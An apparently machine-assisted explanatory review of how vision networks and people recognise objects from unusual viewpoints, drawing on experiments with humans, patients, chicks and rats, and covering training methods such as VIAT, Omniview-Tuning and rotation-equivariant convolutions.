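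Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, which helps most when the outline is uninformative. Networks seem to use shading as one more surface pattern. The researchers suggest that this pattern helps networks most in canonical views because the training photographs contain more examples of it there. Their account combines both explanations, since it holds that networks depend on surface cues and have learned those cues mainly from canonical views.

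The human pattern may partly reflect a ceiling, since people had only 5 points left to gain in canonical views, though they gained none of them. The networks' 4-point difference would mean less if they started from a lower score in noncanonical views, because a cue that helps in proportion to existing accuracy would add fewer points there. All the objects were upright, so the study doesn't show how networks would use shading on an elephant lying on its side.

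### What retraining revealed

The team also retrained ViT to classify by shape, using shaded images whose texture didn't indicate the answer. In one version, they retrained only the final layer, which turns existing features into a label, and used only canonical views. ViT then correctly classified 97.8% of shaded canonical images and 92.4% of noncanonical ones. Before retraining, it had classified 62% of shaded images by shape. The original network must therefore have already had much of the necessary shape information but given it too little weight.

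When the team retrained all the layers, again using only canonical views, accuracy on noncanonical images rose to 99.3% with shading and 97.2% without. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the missing-views explanation.

Three things call for caution. Training and testing used the same 100 3D models, so the network may have learned these particular elephants and mugs rather than what elephants and mugs look like in general. It had also trained earlier on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, which may have included many objects seen from behind. Finally, when a distant camera is level with an object, the outline from behind is the mirror image of the outline from in front, so the flat noncanonical images were probably less new to the network than they sound.

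### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A cleaner experiment would vary the surface and pose of one 3D bus separately. Suppose a network gets 95% of images right when the bus is upright with its normal paint and windows, and 60% when it is on its side. Suppose it gets 80% right when the same bus is plain grey and upright. If it then gets 45% right with the grey bus on its side, the drop is 35 points with or without the surface detail, so losing that detail can't be the cause. If it gets 75% right instead, the drop is only 5 points, and most of the original drop probably came from surface details that the turn removed.

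The experimenter could also change a single detail. If the network fails on a tipped bus because the windows are out of view, painting windows on the roof should restore the right answer. Similarly, thickening the legs of the stretcher that networks called a matchstick, without changing its pose, would show whether the thin legs caused the error.

These tests show what a trained network relies on, but not why it came to rely on it. To find out why, an experimenter would have to train several networks from scratch on the same number of images. One group would be trained only on upright objects, a second would also get turned objects from categories other than buses, and a third would get turned buses too. Within each group, some networks would be trained on objects with normal surfaces and others on objects whose surfaces give no clue to the label. If turned views help equally with both kinds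 of surface, the lack of those views matters regardless of surface detail. If uninformative surfaces remove most of the drop in accuracy on turned objects even when every training object is upright, reliance on surface detail is the bigger problem.

Madan and colleagues controlled which views each network saw during training but did not vary how informative the objects' surfaces were. Cutler and colleagues controlled the surfaces and viewpoints in their tests, but their networks learned mostly from photo collections whose views they did not control. Neither team tipped objects over, although in rendered tests tipping lowers accuracy more than turning objects on their base. Large vision-language models are even harder to study with controlled training, because retraining one from scratch for each condition would be extremely expensive.

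## Do findings about human and animal vision point to the views on which models fail?

Findings about human and animal vision point only roughly to the views on which models fail. The kinds of view that slow people down also tend to lower models' accuracy, but people's errors are a poor guide to which individual images a model will get wrong. Research on vision has helped more with making sure that a test is fair.

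Two claims are easy to confuse. The first predicts that views that are hard for people are also hard for models. This can hold only if people and models have trouble for similar reasons or have learned from similar views. The second is that changes people or animals handle easily make fair tests for models. If an observer succeeds, the image must contain enough information, so a lack of information can't explain a model's failure. This second claim would be true even if the model worked nothing like a brain.

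The first claim points to views that people find hard, and the second to views that they find easy. Both claims fit views that people get right but need extra time to recognise, and psychologists have been finding such views for more than fifty years.

### Slower with every degree

In 1971, Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of abstract objects made of ten cubes joined in a bent chain, and asked whether each pair showed the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. Response time rose linearly with the angle between the two, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180. It made little difference whether the rotation was in-plane or out-of-plane. The usual interpretation is that people turn one object in their minds until it lines up with the other.

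Jolicoeur (1985) found a smaller effect of the same kind when people named drawings of familiar things rotated in the image plane. Naming times rose with rotation up to about 120 degrees, then levelled off or fell towards 180. The effect shrank when people saw the same drawings again.

These results suggest testing a model at many angles instead of just upright and upside down. Abbas and Deny did this and found the lowest accuracy at 90 degrees. Their main test used other kinds of rotation and measured errors instead of time, so the human and model curves need not match. But neither curve supports the assumption that the largest turn is the hardest.

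The effect of angle also depends on the task. Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025), in *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses*, tested 12 surveyors from Britain's national mapping agency and 12 people without that experience. When people had to tell two different rotated letters apart, such as P and L, almost everyone was right and the angle made no clear difference. When they had to tell a rotated letter from its mirror image, performance depended on the angle. There was no sign of an angle effect when they matched street and aerial photographs of houses, although 24 people may be too few to detect a small one.

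Skog and colleagues attribute the difference to the features available. A P has a closed curve and an L doesn't, so telling them apart doesn't require lining them up. A letter and its mirror image have the same features in a different arrangement. A mirror image is therefore a good wrong answer in a test of models, because a model can't reject it just by checking which parts are present.

There is some reason to expect networks to have trouble telling left-right mirror images apart. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) tested networks for a range of effects known from psychology. It measured how similarly a network represents two images by the distance between its internal responses to them. People see left-right mirror images as more alike than top-bottom ones, and neurons in monkey visual cortex also respond to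 them more similarly. All five ImageNet-trained networks in the study showed the same pattern. This is harmless when the task is to name a bus, because its mirror image is still called a bus, but it could be a problem in a task like Shepard and Metzler's.

The closest test of current models is the OR-Bench question in which they must pick the picture that shows an object after a given turn. GPT-5.4 did far worse on it than people. So the oldest finding here points to one of the clearest failures of a recent model. GPT-5.4 may lack mental rotation, but it could also have misunderstood the direction of the turn or misjudged the angle.

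### Why people prefer some views

Palmer, Rosch and Chase also measured how quickly people named objects, and found that people were faster with the views that others had rated highly. A simple test of the first claim would therefore be to rank an object's views by how quickly people name the object from each one, and check whether a model's accuracy follows the same order.

Al-Tahan and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing whether the views that people find hard are also the ones on which models fail. It supports the claim for broad kinds of view, since people and networks had trouble with the same angles.

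A view can be easy because it shows many of the object's distinctive parts or because it is familiar, and familiarity alone may explain why models and people agree. Mezuman and Weiss found that the views people prefer are usually also the most common ones on the web, where most training pictures come from. A network trained on many photographs of horses from the side would find that view easy, as people do, even if it recognised horses in a completely different way.

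An experimenter could separate the two causes by inventing objects and making an uninformative view the most common one during training. If people then did best on the informative view and the network did best on the common one, their agreement on ordinary objects would mostly come from photographers' habits.

The most productive idea taken from research on human and animal vision has been to compare an object's preferred view with an unusual one. Ollikka and colleagues used this comparison to show that, in their images, turning an object lowers the accuracy of pure vision networks but not of people with enough time. People found the images hard when they saw them only briefly, but their success with longer viewing showed that the test was fair.

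### Parts or remembered views?

For decades, psychologists disagreed about how people recognise an object from a new angle. Biederman (1987) proposed that people break an object into simple solid shapes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, and remember how these fit together. People can identify the shapes from edge properties that stay the same from most angles, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. Turning an object should therefore have little effect on recognition until a part disappears or a new one comes into sight.

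The rival theory holds that people store particular views and compare new ones with them. In an experiment by Tarr and Pinker (1989), people practised recognising letter-like shapes in a few orientations. When the shapes then appeared in new orientations, response times rose with the distance from the nearest practised one. In its simplest form, the theory predicts a response time of

$$t = t_0 + k\,\min_i d(\theta,\theta_i)$$

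where θ is the new orientation, the θ_i are the practised ones, d is the angle between two orientations, and t₀ and k are constants. Someone who had practised at 0 and 90 degrees would treat a shape at 120 degrees as 30 degrees away from a familiar view, not 120.

Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) tested the idea with computer-generated objects that looked like bent paper clips. People saw each object from two ranges of views 75 degrees apart. They later made the fewest errors on views between these ranges, more on views beyond them, and most on views reached by turning the object about a different axis. Supporters of Biederman's theory objected that bent wires have no distinctive parts, so the theory doesn't apply to them. Biederman's own experiments mostly used objects with clear parts, which favoured his theory. People may well use both methods, depending on the object.

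A fair test of the dispute would be to turn a bus 30 degrees in a way that keeps its front and one side in sight, then 30 degrees in a way that hides the front. If accuracy falls only in the second case, the loss of parts matters more than the angle. If it falls equally in both, distance from familiar views is the better explanation, provided the two new views are about equally rare in the training data.

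Jacob and colleagues tested the role of parts in a different way. To people, an object broken at a natural joint looks more like the original than one broken somewhere else. None of the five trained networks showed this effect in its final layer. In one, VGG-16, the effect appeared in intermediate layers and then reversed.

This result is evidence against the idea that these networks divide objects into parts as people do. It fits with Madan and colleagues' finding that networks need training on varied views, but it doesn't prove that networks store views. It also isn't direct evidence about accuracy on turned objects. All five networks date from 2015 or earlier.

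### End-on views and what patients could not do

Marr and Nishihara (1978) proposed that the brain describes a shape relative to the object's own axes, such as the long axis of a bus, so that the description stays the same when the object turns. The brain must first find those axes in the image. A foreshortened view should be especially hard because it hides the length of the main axis.

Studies of brain damage seemed to fit. Patients with damage towards the back of the right half of the brain could name objects photographed from the usual angles, but did badly when the same objects were shown from unusual ones (Warrington and Taylor, 1973). They still knew what the objects were, and their eyesight was good enough for the ordinary photographs.

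Unusual views often both foreshorten an object and hide its most distinctive feature. Humphreys and Riddoch (1984) tried to separate the two effects. Four patients with right-sided brain damage had trouble mainly with foreshortened views, while a fifth patient had trouble mainly when the distinctive feature was hidden. This shows that the two problems can occur separately, but there were too few patients to show how common either is.

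Separating foreshortening from the loss of distinctive features would also make a good test for models. A bus seen from straight ahead is strongly foreshortened but still shows its windscreen, headlights and destination sign. Seen from directly below, it keeps its full length but hides all three. A tester would also have to keep the bus the same size in both pictures. The tests described so far mostly mix these effects, so they can't show which one harms recognition more.

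Jacob and colleagues ran a test that gets closer to how networks represent solid shape. It uses drawings of two boxes in different orientations, which differ in a small Y-shaped set of lines. People can quickly spot the odd box among the others. They are much slower when the same lines differ in a flat pattern that doesn't look like a box, so their speed must come from seeing the boxes as solid. For each network, the team calculated

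$$\frac{d_1 - d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

where d₁ is the distance between the two boxes and d₂ the distance between the two flat patterns. A positive value would mean that the network separates the boxes more than the flat patterns, as people do. In VGG-16 it was near zero or negative in every layer, and none of the other trained networks showed the human effect.

The flat patterns contain the same difference in lines, so this test shows what the networks are missing more clearly than most naming tests do. However, it measures internal distances, and a network that represents boxes this way could still name them correctly.

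Findings from these patients also suggest testing matching separately from naming. In a later study, Warrington and Taylor (1978) asked patients to match a usual view of an object with an unusual view of the same object, or to match two different-looking objects with the same function. Patients with right-sided damage had trouble with the first task, and those with left-sided damage had trouble with the second. A model can show a similar split. VGGT matches views about as well as people do but was never trained to name anything. The resemblance is only in the pattern of success and failure, because VGGT has no damaged part and just learned a different task.

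### Upside-down faces

Faces are the best-known example of something people recognise less well upside down. Yin (1969) found that inversion reduces people's accuracy more for faces than for other objects, such as houses. This comparison is essential because almost anything is somewhat harder to recognise upside down. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* compared faces with camels and elephants because these animals also have a standard layout, with a head at the top and four legs below.

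Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the effect was stronger in VGG-Face, a network that identifies people, than in a network trained on objects. One would expect this if the effect comes from long practice with upright faces.

The Thatcher illusion, which Thompson described in 1980 using a photograph of Margaret Thatcher, shows that people can miss distortions in an inverted face. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down within an upright face makes it look grotesque, but when the whole picture is turned over, the face looks almost normal.

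To test networks for the illusion, Jacob and colleagues measured the distance d between a normal face and its altered version, once with both upright and once with both inverted. They then calculated

$$\frac{d_{upright} - d_{inverted}}{d_{upright} + d_{inverted}}$$

The index is 0.5 if the distance is 3 when the faces are upright and 1 when they are inverted, and zero if inversion makes no difference. VGG-Face had a strongly positive index that rose through its layers. VGG-16, which has a similar design but was trained on objects, had a positive index in some later layers and a slightly negative one in the last two. A version with random weights showed no effect. Among the five object-trained networks, only GoogLeNet showed the illusion in its final layer.

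*Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two face networks with quite different designs detected changes in how facial features were arranged, as well as changes in the features themselves. This is an exception to the view that convolutional networks generally ignore the arrangement of parts.

Newer evidence comes from models that generate images. These learn to remove noise from pictures, and they tend to make larger errors on a picture that is unlike those they learned from. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, flipped the eyes and mouths in 140 photographs of faces and measured how much the errors of 25 image and video generators rose. People rated how natural the same pictures looked. The scores below are divided by the spread of each observer's scores, so that people and models are comparable:

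| | Upright faces | Inverted faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.73 | 1.09 |
| Median of the 25 generators | 2.24 | 0.84 |

Inversion reduced the effect by about 60% in both cases. The models also agreed fairly well with people about individual faces, with a median correlation of 0.75. Much of this agreement came from the large difference between upright and inverted faces. When Fukiage removed that difference, the correlation fell to 0.41. The effect also appeared in generators trained only on ImageNet, so it doesn't require training on a special collection of faces.

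These results support the first claim, but they don't give a diagnostic case for unusual poses, because people also fail to notice the changes in inverted faces. A model without the illusion might even be better if it could spot flipped eyes in any orientation, so the goal of matching human vision conflicts here with the goal of robustness.

The illusion might still lead to better tests with other images. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, includes altered faces, as well as words with single letters turned upside down. It blurs the edges around the flipped eyes and mouth, because a network could otherwise detect the cut instead of the strange face. A similar test could flip the wheels or windows of a bus, then check whether a model detects the change when the bus is on its roof.

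### Learning that two views belong together

Part of the brain's tolerance to change comes from experience. Li and DiCarlo (2008) recorded from monkey neurons that respond to particular objects wherever they appear. When a monkey moved its eyes towards an object at one chosen position, the experimenters swapped it for a different object during the eye movement. After an hour or two, the neurons' responses to the two objects had become more alike at that position but had changed little elsewhere.

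The likely explanation is that the visual system treats images seen in close succession as views of the same object. This usually works because one object rarely turns into another from one moment to the next. However, the experiment changed tolerance to position, and it doesn't show that tolerance to rotation works the same way.

A matching experiment on networks would train a model on videos in which a turning bus becomes a truck at one angle. If the model later confused the two only near that angle, its tolerance to rotation would depend on which images had followed each other in training. O'Connell and colleagues have already shown that linking an object's views helps networks, but their networks learned only from correct links.

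Wood's experiments with chicks test how little visual experience is enough to recognise an object from new views. Chicks can be hatched in darkness and raised without a parent, so the experimenter controls everything they see. In the first study, from 2013, each of 35 chicks spent its first week with one virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week Wood showed each chick its own object and an unfamiliar one, and measured which it stayed closer to. The chicks recognised their object from 11 new ranges of views.

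Wood and Wood (2015) made the task harder in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*. Ten chicks saw only three images of an object, 15 degrees apart. The tests turned it by up to 60 degrees sideways and 60 degrees up or down. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, which made it look as similar as possible to what the chicks had seen. They still preferred their own object in 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The margin is small, but it probably understates what the chicks could recognise, because a chick that recognises its object may still wander off.

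*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with solid-looking objects recognised them from new views, while chicks raised with line drawings stayed at chance. Shading and surface detail therefore seem to help a young visual system learn shape, even though adults recognise line drawings easily.

Networks usually train on millions of images, which makes it unfair to compare them with the chicks. To make the comparison fair, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and trained networks only on images from a camera moving around it. With five different training methods, the networks got between 68.5% and 82.6% right on new views.

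Networks that learned by treating neighbouring video frames as related also did well and badly on the same views as the chicks. All but one matched the chicks' average pattern at least as closely as a typical chick did. This is some of the best support for the first claim, and here the animals and models had seen the same things.

However, the test didn't expose failures, because the networks passed it. It may be too easy, since a 34-layer network with random weights scored 76.1% without any training on images. The networks also had help that the chicks didn't. To read out the networks' answers, Pandey and colleagues trained a simple classifier with the correct labels on 11 of the 12 ranges of views, though the networks still beat chance when the classifier learned from only one range. The test also used only two objects, so passing it doesn't show that a network could pick out a bus among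 hundreds of categories.

### What rats add

*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025) compared VGG-16 with rats from three earlier experiments. In one, rats learned to tell two objects apart and then saw them in new combinations of size and rotation, up to 60 degrees either way about the vertical axis. The team blurred the images to match a rat's poor eyesight and shifted them to imitate its head movements. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer of the network.

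The rats got about 70% of the new combinations right. The network reached that level around its middle layers, and its deepest layers got close to 90%. The combinations that were hard for the rats also tended to be hard for the middle layers, with a correlation of about 0.8. This kind of rotation therefore exposes no weakness in the network, and rats handle it no better than the network does.

By contrast, when the rats saw an object only through random holes in a mask, they lost little accuracy, and only the network's deepest layers did comparably well. Training the network on blurred images let somewhat earlier layers match the rats, so poor eyesight may partly explain why rats cope so well.

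The masks also show which parts of an object an observer uses. If answers are usually right when a part is visible and wrong when it is hidden, the observer probably depends on that part. Muratore and colleagues turned the important regions from different views back to the same position and compared them. For a three-lobed object, the regions overlapped by about 30% in individual rats and by at most 20% in the standard network. An ideal observer that had memorised every view reached about 60%. The rats kept using the tips of the lobes as the object turned, while the features the network used varied more.

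The method used with the rats could be the most useful contribution of that research to testing models. Applied to a bus, it would show whether a model keeps using the windows and wheels or switches to something else when the bus tips over. A diagnostic case has to reveal this, and the method works even when the model's answers are correct.

However, the rats' abilities have clear limits. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) gave 11 rats and 45 people the same task with two kinds of shape. On new sizes, positions and rotations, people scored 94.34% and rats 62.29%. When the shapes turned about all three axes, the rats fell to 58.56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Differences in brightness explained part of the rats' performance.

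People are therefore the better standard for the second claim. If a rat succeeds, the image contains enough information to choose between the two shapes the rat was trained on, but naming an object requires much more. We learn very little about whether a test is fair when a rat fails it.

### Same difficulty, different errors

Rats and people agreed only weakly on which views were hard in the study by Schnell and colleagues, so views that are hard for people may not be hard for other visual systems. The correlation between rats and people across pairs of images was 0.18. Noise in the data limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.60, so the corrected value is roughly 0.18/0.60, or 0.3.

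Ollikka and colleagues found that even people who saw the images only briefly made different errors from networks. Human difficulty therefore predicts which kinds of view models fail on, such as views from above, but does not reliably predict which single images they fail on. Testing only the images that people find hardest would miss many of a model's failures, including some on images that people find easy.

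Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a more basic difference by reversing the experiment in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The experiments described so far tested whether a model gives the same answer to images that look like the same object to people. This paper tested whether images that are the same to a model also look the same to people.

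Researchers gave a network a photograph and recorded its activity at one stage. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activity. The resulting image, called a *model metamer*, also produces nearly the same activity as the photograph at every later stage. If the network discards only information that people also ignore, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

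People who sorted metamers from the last stages of ten vision networks into 16 categories did little better than chance (about 6%). Many of the images looked like noise. The networks still gave the metamers the same labels as the original photographs.

Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained without labels. Training on images that make a network rely less on texture didn't help. Training on images altered to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still did much worse on them than on ordinary photographs. Other networks often failed on the same metamers as people, so each network seems to ignore some things that other networks don't.

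A model can thus have both too little invariance and too much. It may fail to recognise a bus on its side, yet treat a patch of noise as a bus. Tests based on changes that people tolerate can find only the first fault. Metamers show that passing such a test is weak evidence that a model sees as people do, but they don't undermine the second claim, because a failure on a clear picture of an overturned bus is still a failure.

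Metamers are also made by changing an image's pixels, not by turning an object. To study pose, researchers could instead vary an object's rotation and position, and search for poses in which a truck produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a bus does. People could then judge whether the two look alike.

### Which findings have produced useful tests?

Few of these findings have led to full diagnostic cases. Comparing usual and unusual views has revealed many model errors that people don't make, but researchers have mostly guessed at which features cause them. The test with boxes and flat patterns better isolates the information that models miss, but it measures distances between a model's internal representations rather than wrong answers.

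Most of the other findings have only suggested tests. The most promising test is probably one that separates the effects of foreshortening from those of hidden features, because it needs only existing 3D models and would address a question that current tests leave open. The chick studies and the rat results on rotation have not exposed a weakness in networks, which did as well as the animals or better.

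| Finding | Derived test | Result in models | Diagnostic case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching time rises with angle (Shepard and Metzler) | Choose the picture that shows an object after a turn | GPT-5.4 got 37.5% right, people 87.2% | Partly: clear failure, cause uncertain |
| Naming time rises with angle (Jolicoeur) | Measure accuracy at many angles | Lowest at 90 degrees, not at 180 | Partly: shows where to look |
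| People name preferred views faster (Palmer and colleagues) | Compare usual and unusual views of one object | Pure vision networks fell from 99.6% to 67.1% | Nearly: features mostly unconfirmed |
| People may use parts (Biederman) | Break objects at natural joints or elsewhere | No trained network showed the human pattern | Suggested only |
| People may store views (Tarr; Bülthoff and Edelman) | Turn an object equally far with and without hiding a part | Not yet separated | Suggested only |
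| People see boxes as solid | Compare boxes with flat patterns that differ in the same lines | No trained network showed the human effect | Nearly: measures distances, not errors |
| End-on views hide the main axis (Marr and Nishihara) | Vary foreshortening and visible features separately | Not yet separated | Suggested only |
| Some patients fail only on unusual views (Warrington and Taylor) | Test naming and matching separately | VGGT matches views without naming them | Suggested only |
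| Inversion hides changes to a face (Thompson) | Flip the eyes and mouth, then invert the face | Strong effect in VGG-Face and in generators | No: people fail too |
| Swapping objects changes neurons' tolerance (Li and DiCarlo) | Train on videos with swapped objects | No direct counterpart yet | Suggested only |
| Chicks recognise new views after seeing one object (Wood) | Train networks on the same views | 68.5% to 82.6% correct | No: networks pass |
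| Rats recognise turned objects | Same objects, with blur and head movements | Deep layers beat the rats | No: networks pass |
| Rats cope with partly covered objects | Show objects through random holes | Only the deepest layers match the rats | Suggested: shows which parts matter |
| People can't recognise model metamers (Feather and colleagues) | Find images that a model treats as the same | Networks keep the original label, people are near chance | No: reveals the opposite fault |

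## What makes a model more robust to unusual views?

Several methods make models more robust, but the largest gains have been measured on rendered objects, often from the same categories as the training objects. On real photographs, the gains are usually a few percentage points. Some methods change the training data, others build a rule into the network, and one changes the picture just before the model classifies it.

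### More data

In the tests by Abbas and Deny, the amount of training data mattered much more for robustness than whether a network was convolutional or a transformer, or whether it was trained with labels. A large enough collection of photographs will contain some objects in unusual poses by chance, such as overturned buses.

*Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for three versions of CLIP with the same type of image encoder. On ImageNet-V+, OpenAI's original, trained on 400 million captioned images, got 45.8% right. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion, got 53.2%, and MetaCLIP, trained on 2.5 billion, got 66.4%. MetaCLIP had only a quarter more data than OpenCLIP, so the choice of images and the training method probably matter as well as the number of images.

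This remedy isn't tied to particular objects, but it is expensive and incomplete. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested image encoders on camera angles missing from their reference pictures. The DINO family, including the recent DINOv3, was the most robust, but every encoder performed worse as the view changed.

### Rotated training images

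Rotating the training images takes almost no extra work and works well for in-plane rotation. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, correctly classified 94.9% of upright pictures and 90.1% of pictures rotated by random multiples of 45 degrees. With standard training, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 49.0% under the same rotations, although ImageNet is a harder test.

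The method can't do the same for out-of-plane rotation, because turning a photograph only moves its pixels. A photo of a bus taken from the kerb shows the same row of windows however it is rotated, and never the roof. This fits the results for Noisy Student, which was trained on rotated images and handled rotated pictures better than pictures in which only the object was rotated.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their models were more robust to some transformations than to others. Shifting a picture or changing its colours imitates a change of position or light quite well, and their models were robust to both. No simple operation on pixels imitates a change of pose.

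Even for in-plane rotation, the training images have to cover the angles that appear in the test. Dinh and Deny (2026) note in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* that the method works best when the training images are spread evenly over that whole range. Singhal and colleagues add that the method can lower accuracy on some categories and helps less with rare ones.

### Training on the views that fool the model

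If turning photographs can't show hidden surfaces, a 3D model of the object can. Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training, or VIAT, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, alternates between searching for bad views and training on them:

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\left[L(f_W(R_i(v)),y_i)\right]+\lambda H(p_i)\right\}$$

The inner problem is the ViewFool search described earlier, which uses the same loss L and entropy term H to learn a distribution p_i of bad views for each object i. The outer problem changes the network's weights W to lower the loss on those views, and the search then has to find new bad views.

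The team built 1,000 3D objects in 100 ImageNet categories and held back one in ten for testing. The search allowed up to 15 regions of bad views per object. After the first round, it updated only a random selection of objects to save time. Bad views of one sofa tend to be bad for other sofas too, so half the time the team drew an object's training views from regions found for another object in its category, which kept the views varied. Each batch contained 32 ordinary photographs for every render.

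An extended version of the study, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, compares VIAT with simply adding renders to the training data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 100 categories, and on bad views of the held-back objects:

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
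|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Random views alone gave about half of ResNet-50's gain and 70% of ViT's, so the search helps, but much of the benefit comes simply from having varied renders. Some of the benefit may come from adapting to rendered images, since even common views helped.

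Unlike the retraining by Alcorn and colleagues, VIAT carried over to new objects, perhaps partly because it used nine training objects per category and they used one. But the new objects all belonged to trained categories, and the gains were much smaller on pictures from other datasets. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D, again counting only trained categories. Accuracy rose more on MIRO, which shows objects from all around (57.4% to 65.9%), and on ImageNet-V, whose views also come from a search (28.2% to 39.0%).

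The team also calculated how far the camera can move before the answer might change, using a smoothed classifier that averages the network's outputs over many slightly different views. For ResNet-50, the guaranteed radius rose from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to up to 18 degrees of yaw but only 3 or 7 degrees about the other two axes. The guarantee holds for views rendered from a reconstruction of the object, which a self-driving car would not have when it encounters an overturned bus.

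VIAT is slow, even though its search takes about three minutes per object instead of ViewFool's eight hours. Training a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 objects took around 400 hours of GPU time, according to *Omniview-Tuning*.

### Pulling an object's views together

That method would be too demanding for large vision-language models, so much of the same team designed Omniview-Tuning to work directly on pictures, without reconstructing objects. They gathered 4.6 million pictures, some rendered and some from videos, of about 95,000 objects and had another model write captions. They had to tell that model what each object was, because otherwise it gave the same object different names from different angles.

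CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Omniview-Tuning calculates a centre for the embeddings of each object, finds the five views farthest from it and pulls them closer:

$$L = L_{text} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\in O_i} \max\left(d(z_{ij},c_i)+m,\;0\right)$$

Here z_ij is the embedding of view j of object i, c_i is the centre, O_i is the set of five outlying views, d measures distance, and m and λ are constants. L_text is CLIP's usual loss, which matches pictures to captions. If most views of a bus lie close together and a few lie far away, training mainly moves those few, in order to preserve the rest of what the model has learned. Most of the model's weights stay fixed for the same reason. The base version of OpenCLIP in the table below has 151 million parameters, and training adjusted only 6.6 million.

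The table shows accuracy before and after training for three of the models. "Base" and "large" are the sizes of the image encoder.

| Test | OpenCLIP, base | OpenCLIP, large | MetaCLIP, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 → 67.8 | 75.2 → 77.3 | 79.1 → 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.8 → 65.0 | 83.7 → 79.2 | 84.1 → 84.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 53.6 → 45.8 | 63.2 → 61.9 | 68.9 → 64.4 |
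| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 61.0 → 50.3 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 81.8 → 77.0 |
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1 → 59.5 | 53.2 → 69.8 | 66.4 → 75.4 |
| ImageNet-V | 54.4 → 61.9 | 65.7 → 72.2 | 77.3 → 79.3 |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9 → 52.8 | 52.4 → 57.3 | 58.9 → 57.0 |
| MIRO | 33.0 → 35.4 | 42.3 → 50.0 | 48.1 → 46.4 |

The 22.4-point gain on ImageNet-V+ should be read with caution because that test uses the 1,000 objects built for VIAT, and some of Omniview-Tuning's training pictures came from the same collection. The gains on the other three viewpoint tests were much smaller. The strongest model, MetaCLIP with the large encoder, gained only 1.8 points on average over the four tests and got slightly worse on MIRO and on OOD-CV's real photographs.

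The ImageNet results understate the losses. Two of the models improved on ImageNet, possibly because the training mix included its training photographs. The base version of OpenCLIP lost about 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

Pulling the views together added to the gain from extra data. Training the large OpenCLIP on the new pictures and captions with only the usual loss raised its average on the viewpoint tests by 2.6 points, while the full method raised it by 8.9. In a test on the base version, choosing the outlying views instead of random ones added only about a point.

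The benefit shrank further when the encoder was used in a model that writes text. With the new encoder, LLaVA-13B's captions named the exact category for 26.4% of ImageNet-V+ images, up from 21.2%. For OOD-CV's photographs of unusual poses, the figure fell from 48.6% to 48.2%.

One round of training took about 12 hours of graphics-processor time for the base encoder and 60 for the large one.

Later work has mostly aimed at spatial tasks, as RotationCue does. *Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (2024) trains DINOv2 to match points on an object across views, and a single training object was enough to improve it. Training on whole scenes sometimes made it worse, although scene-trained models such as VGGT can do as well as people at matching views. Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust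 3D Understanding*, apply learned 3D rotations to a model's internal features. Their method did better at captioning, object detection and spatial reasoning than simply adding the 3D information to the features. It works from several pictures of a scene, so the results don't show how well a model would name an overturned bus in one photograph.

### Networks with rotation built in

An ordinary network has to learn from examples that a sideways window is still a window. Cohen and Welling showed in 2016 how to build this kind of knowledge into a convolutional network, by applying every filter at several orientations. Take a filter F that responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, and a patch P of a photograph that contains such an edge:

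$$F=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives a response of 3. Turning the filter counterclockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives responses of 0, −3 and 0, so the four orientations together give (3, 0, −3, 0). If the photograph itself turns counterclockwise by 90 degrees, the bright column becomes the top row, and the same four filters give (0, 3, 0, −3).

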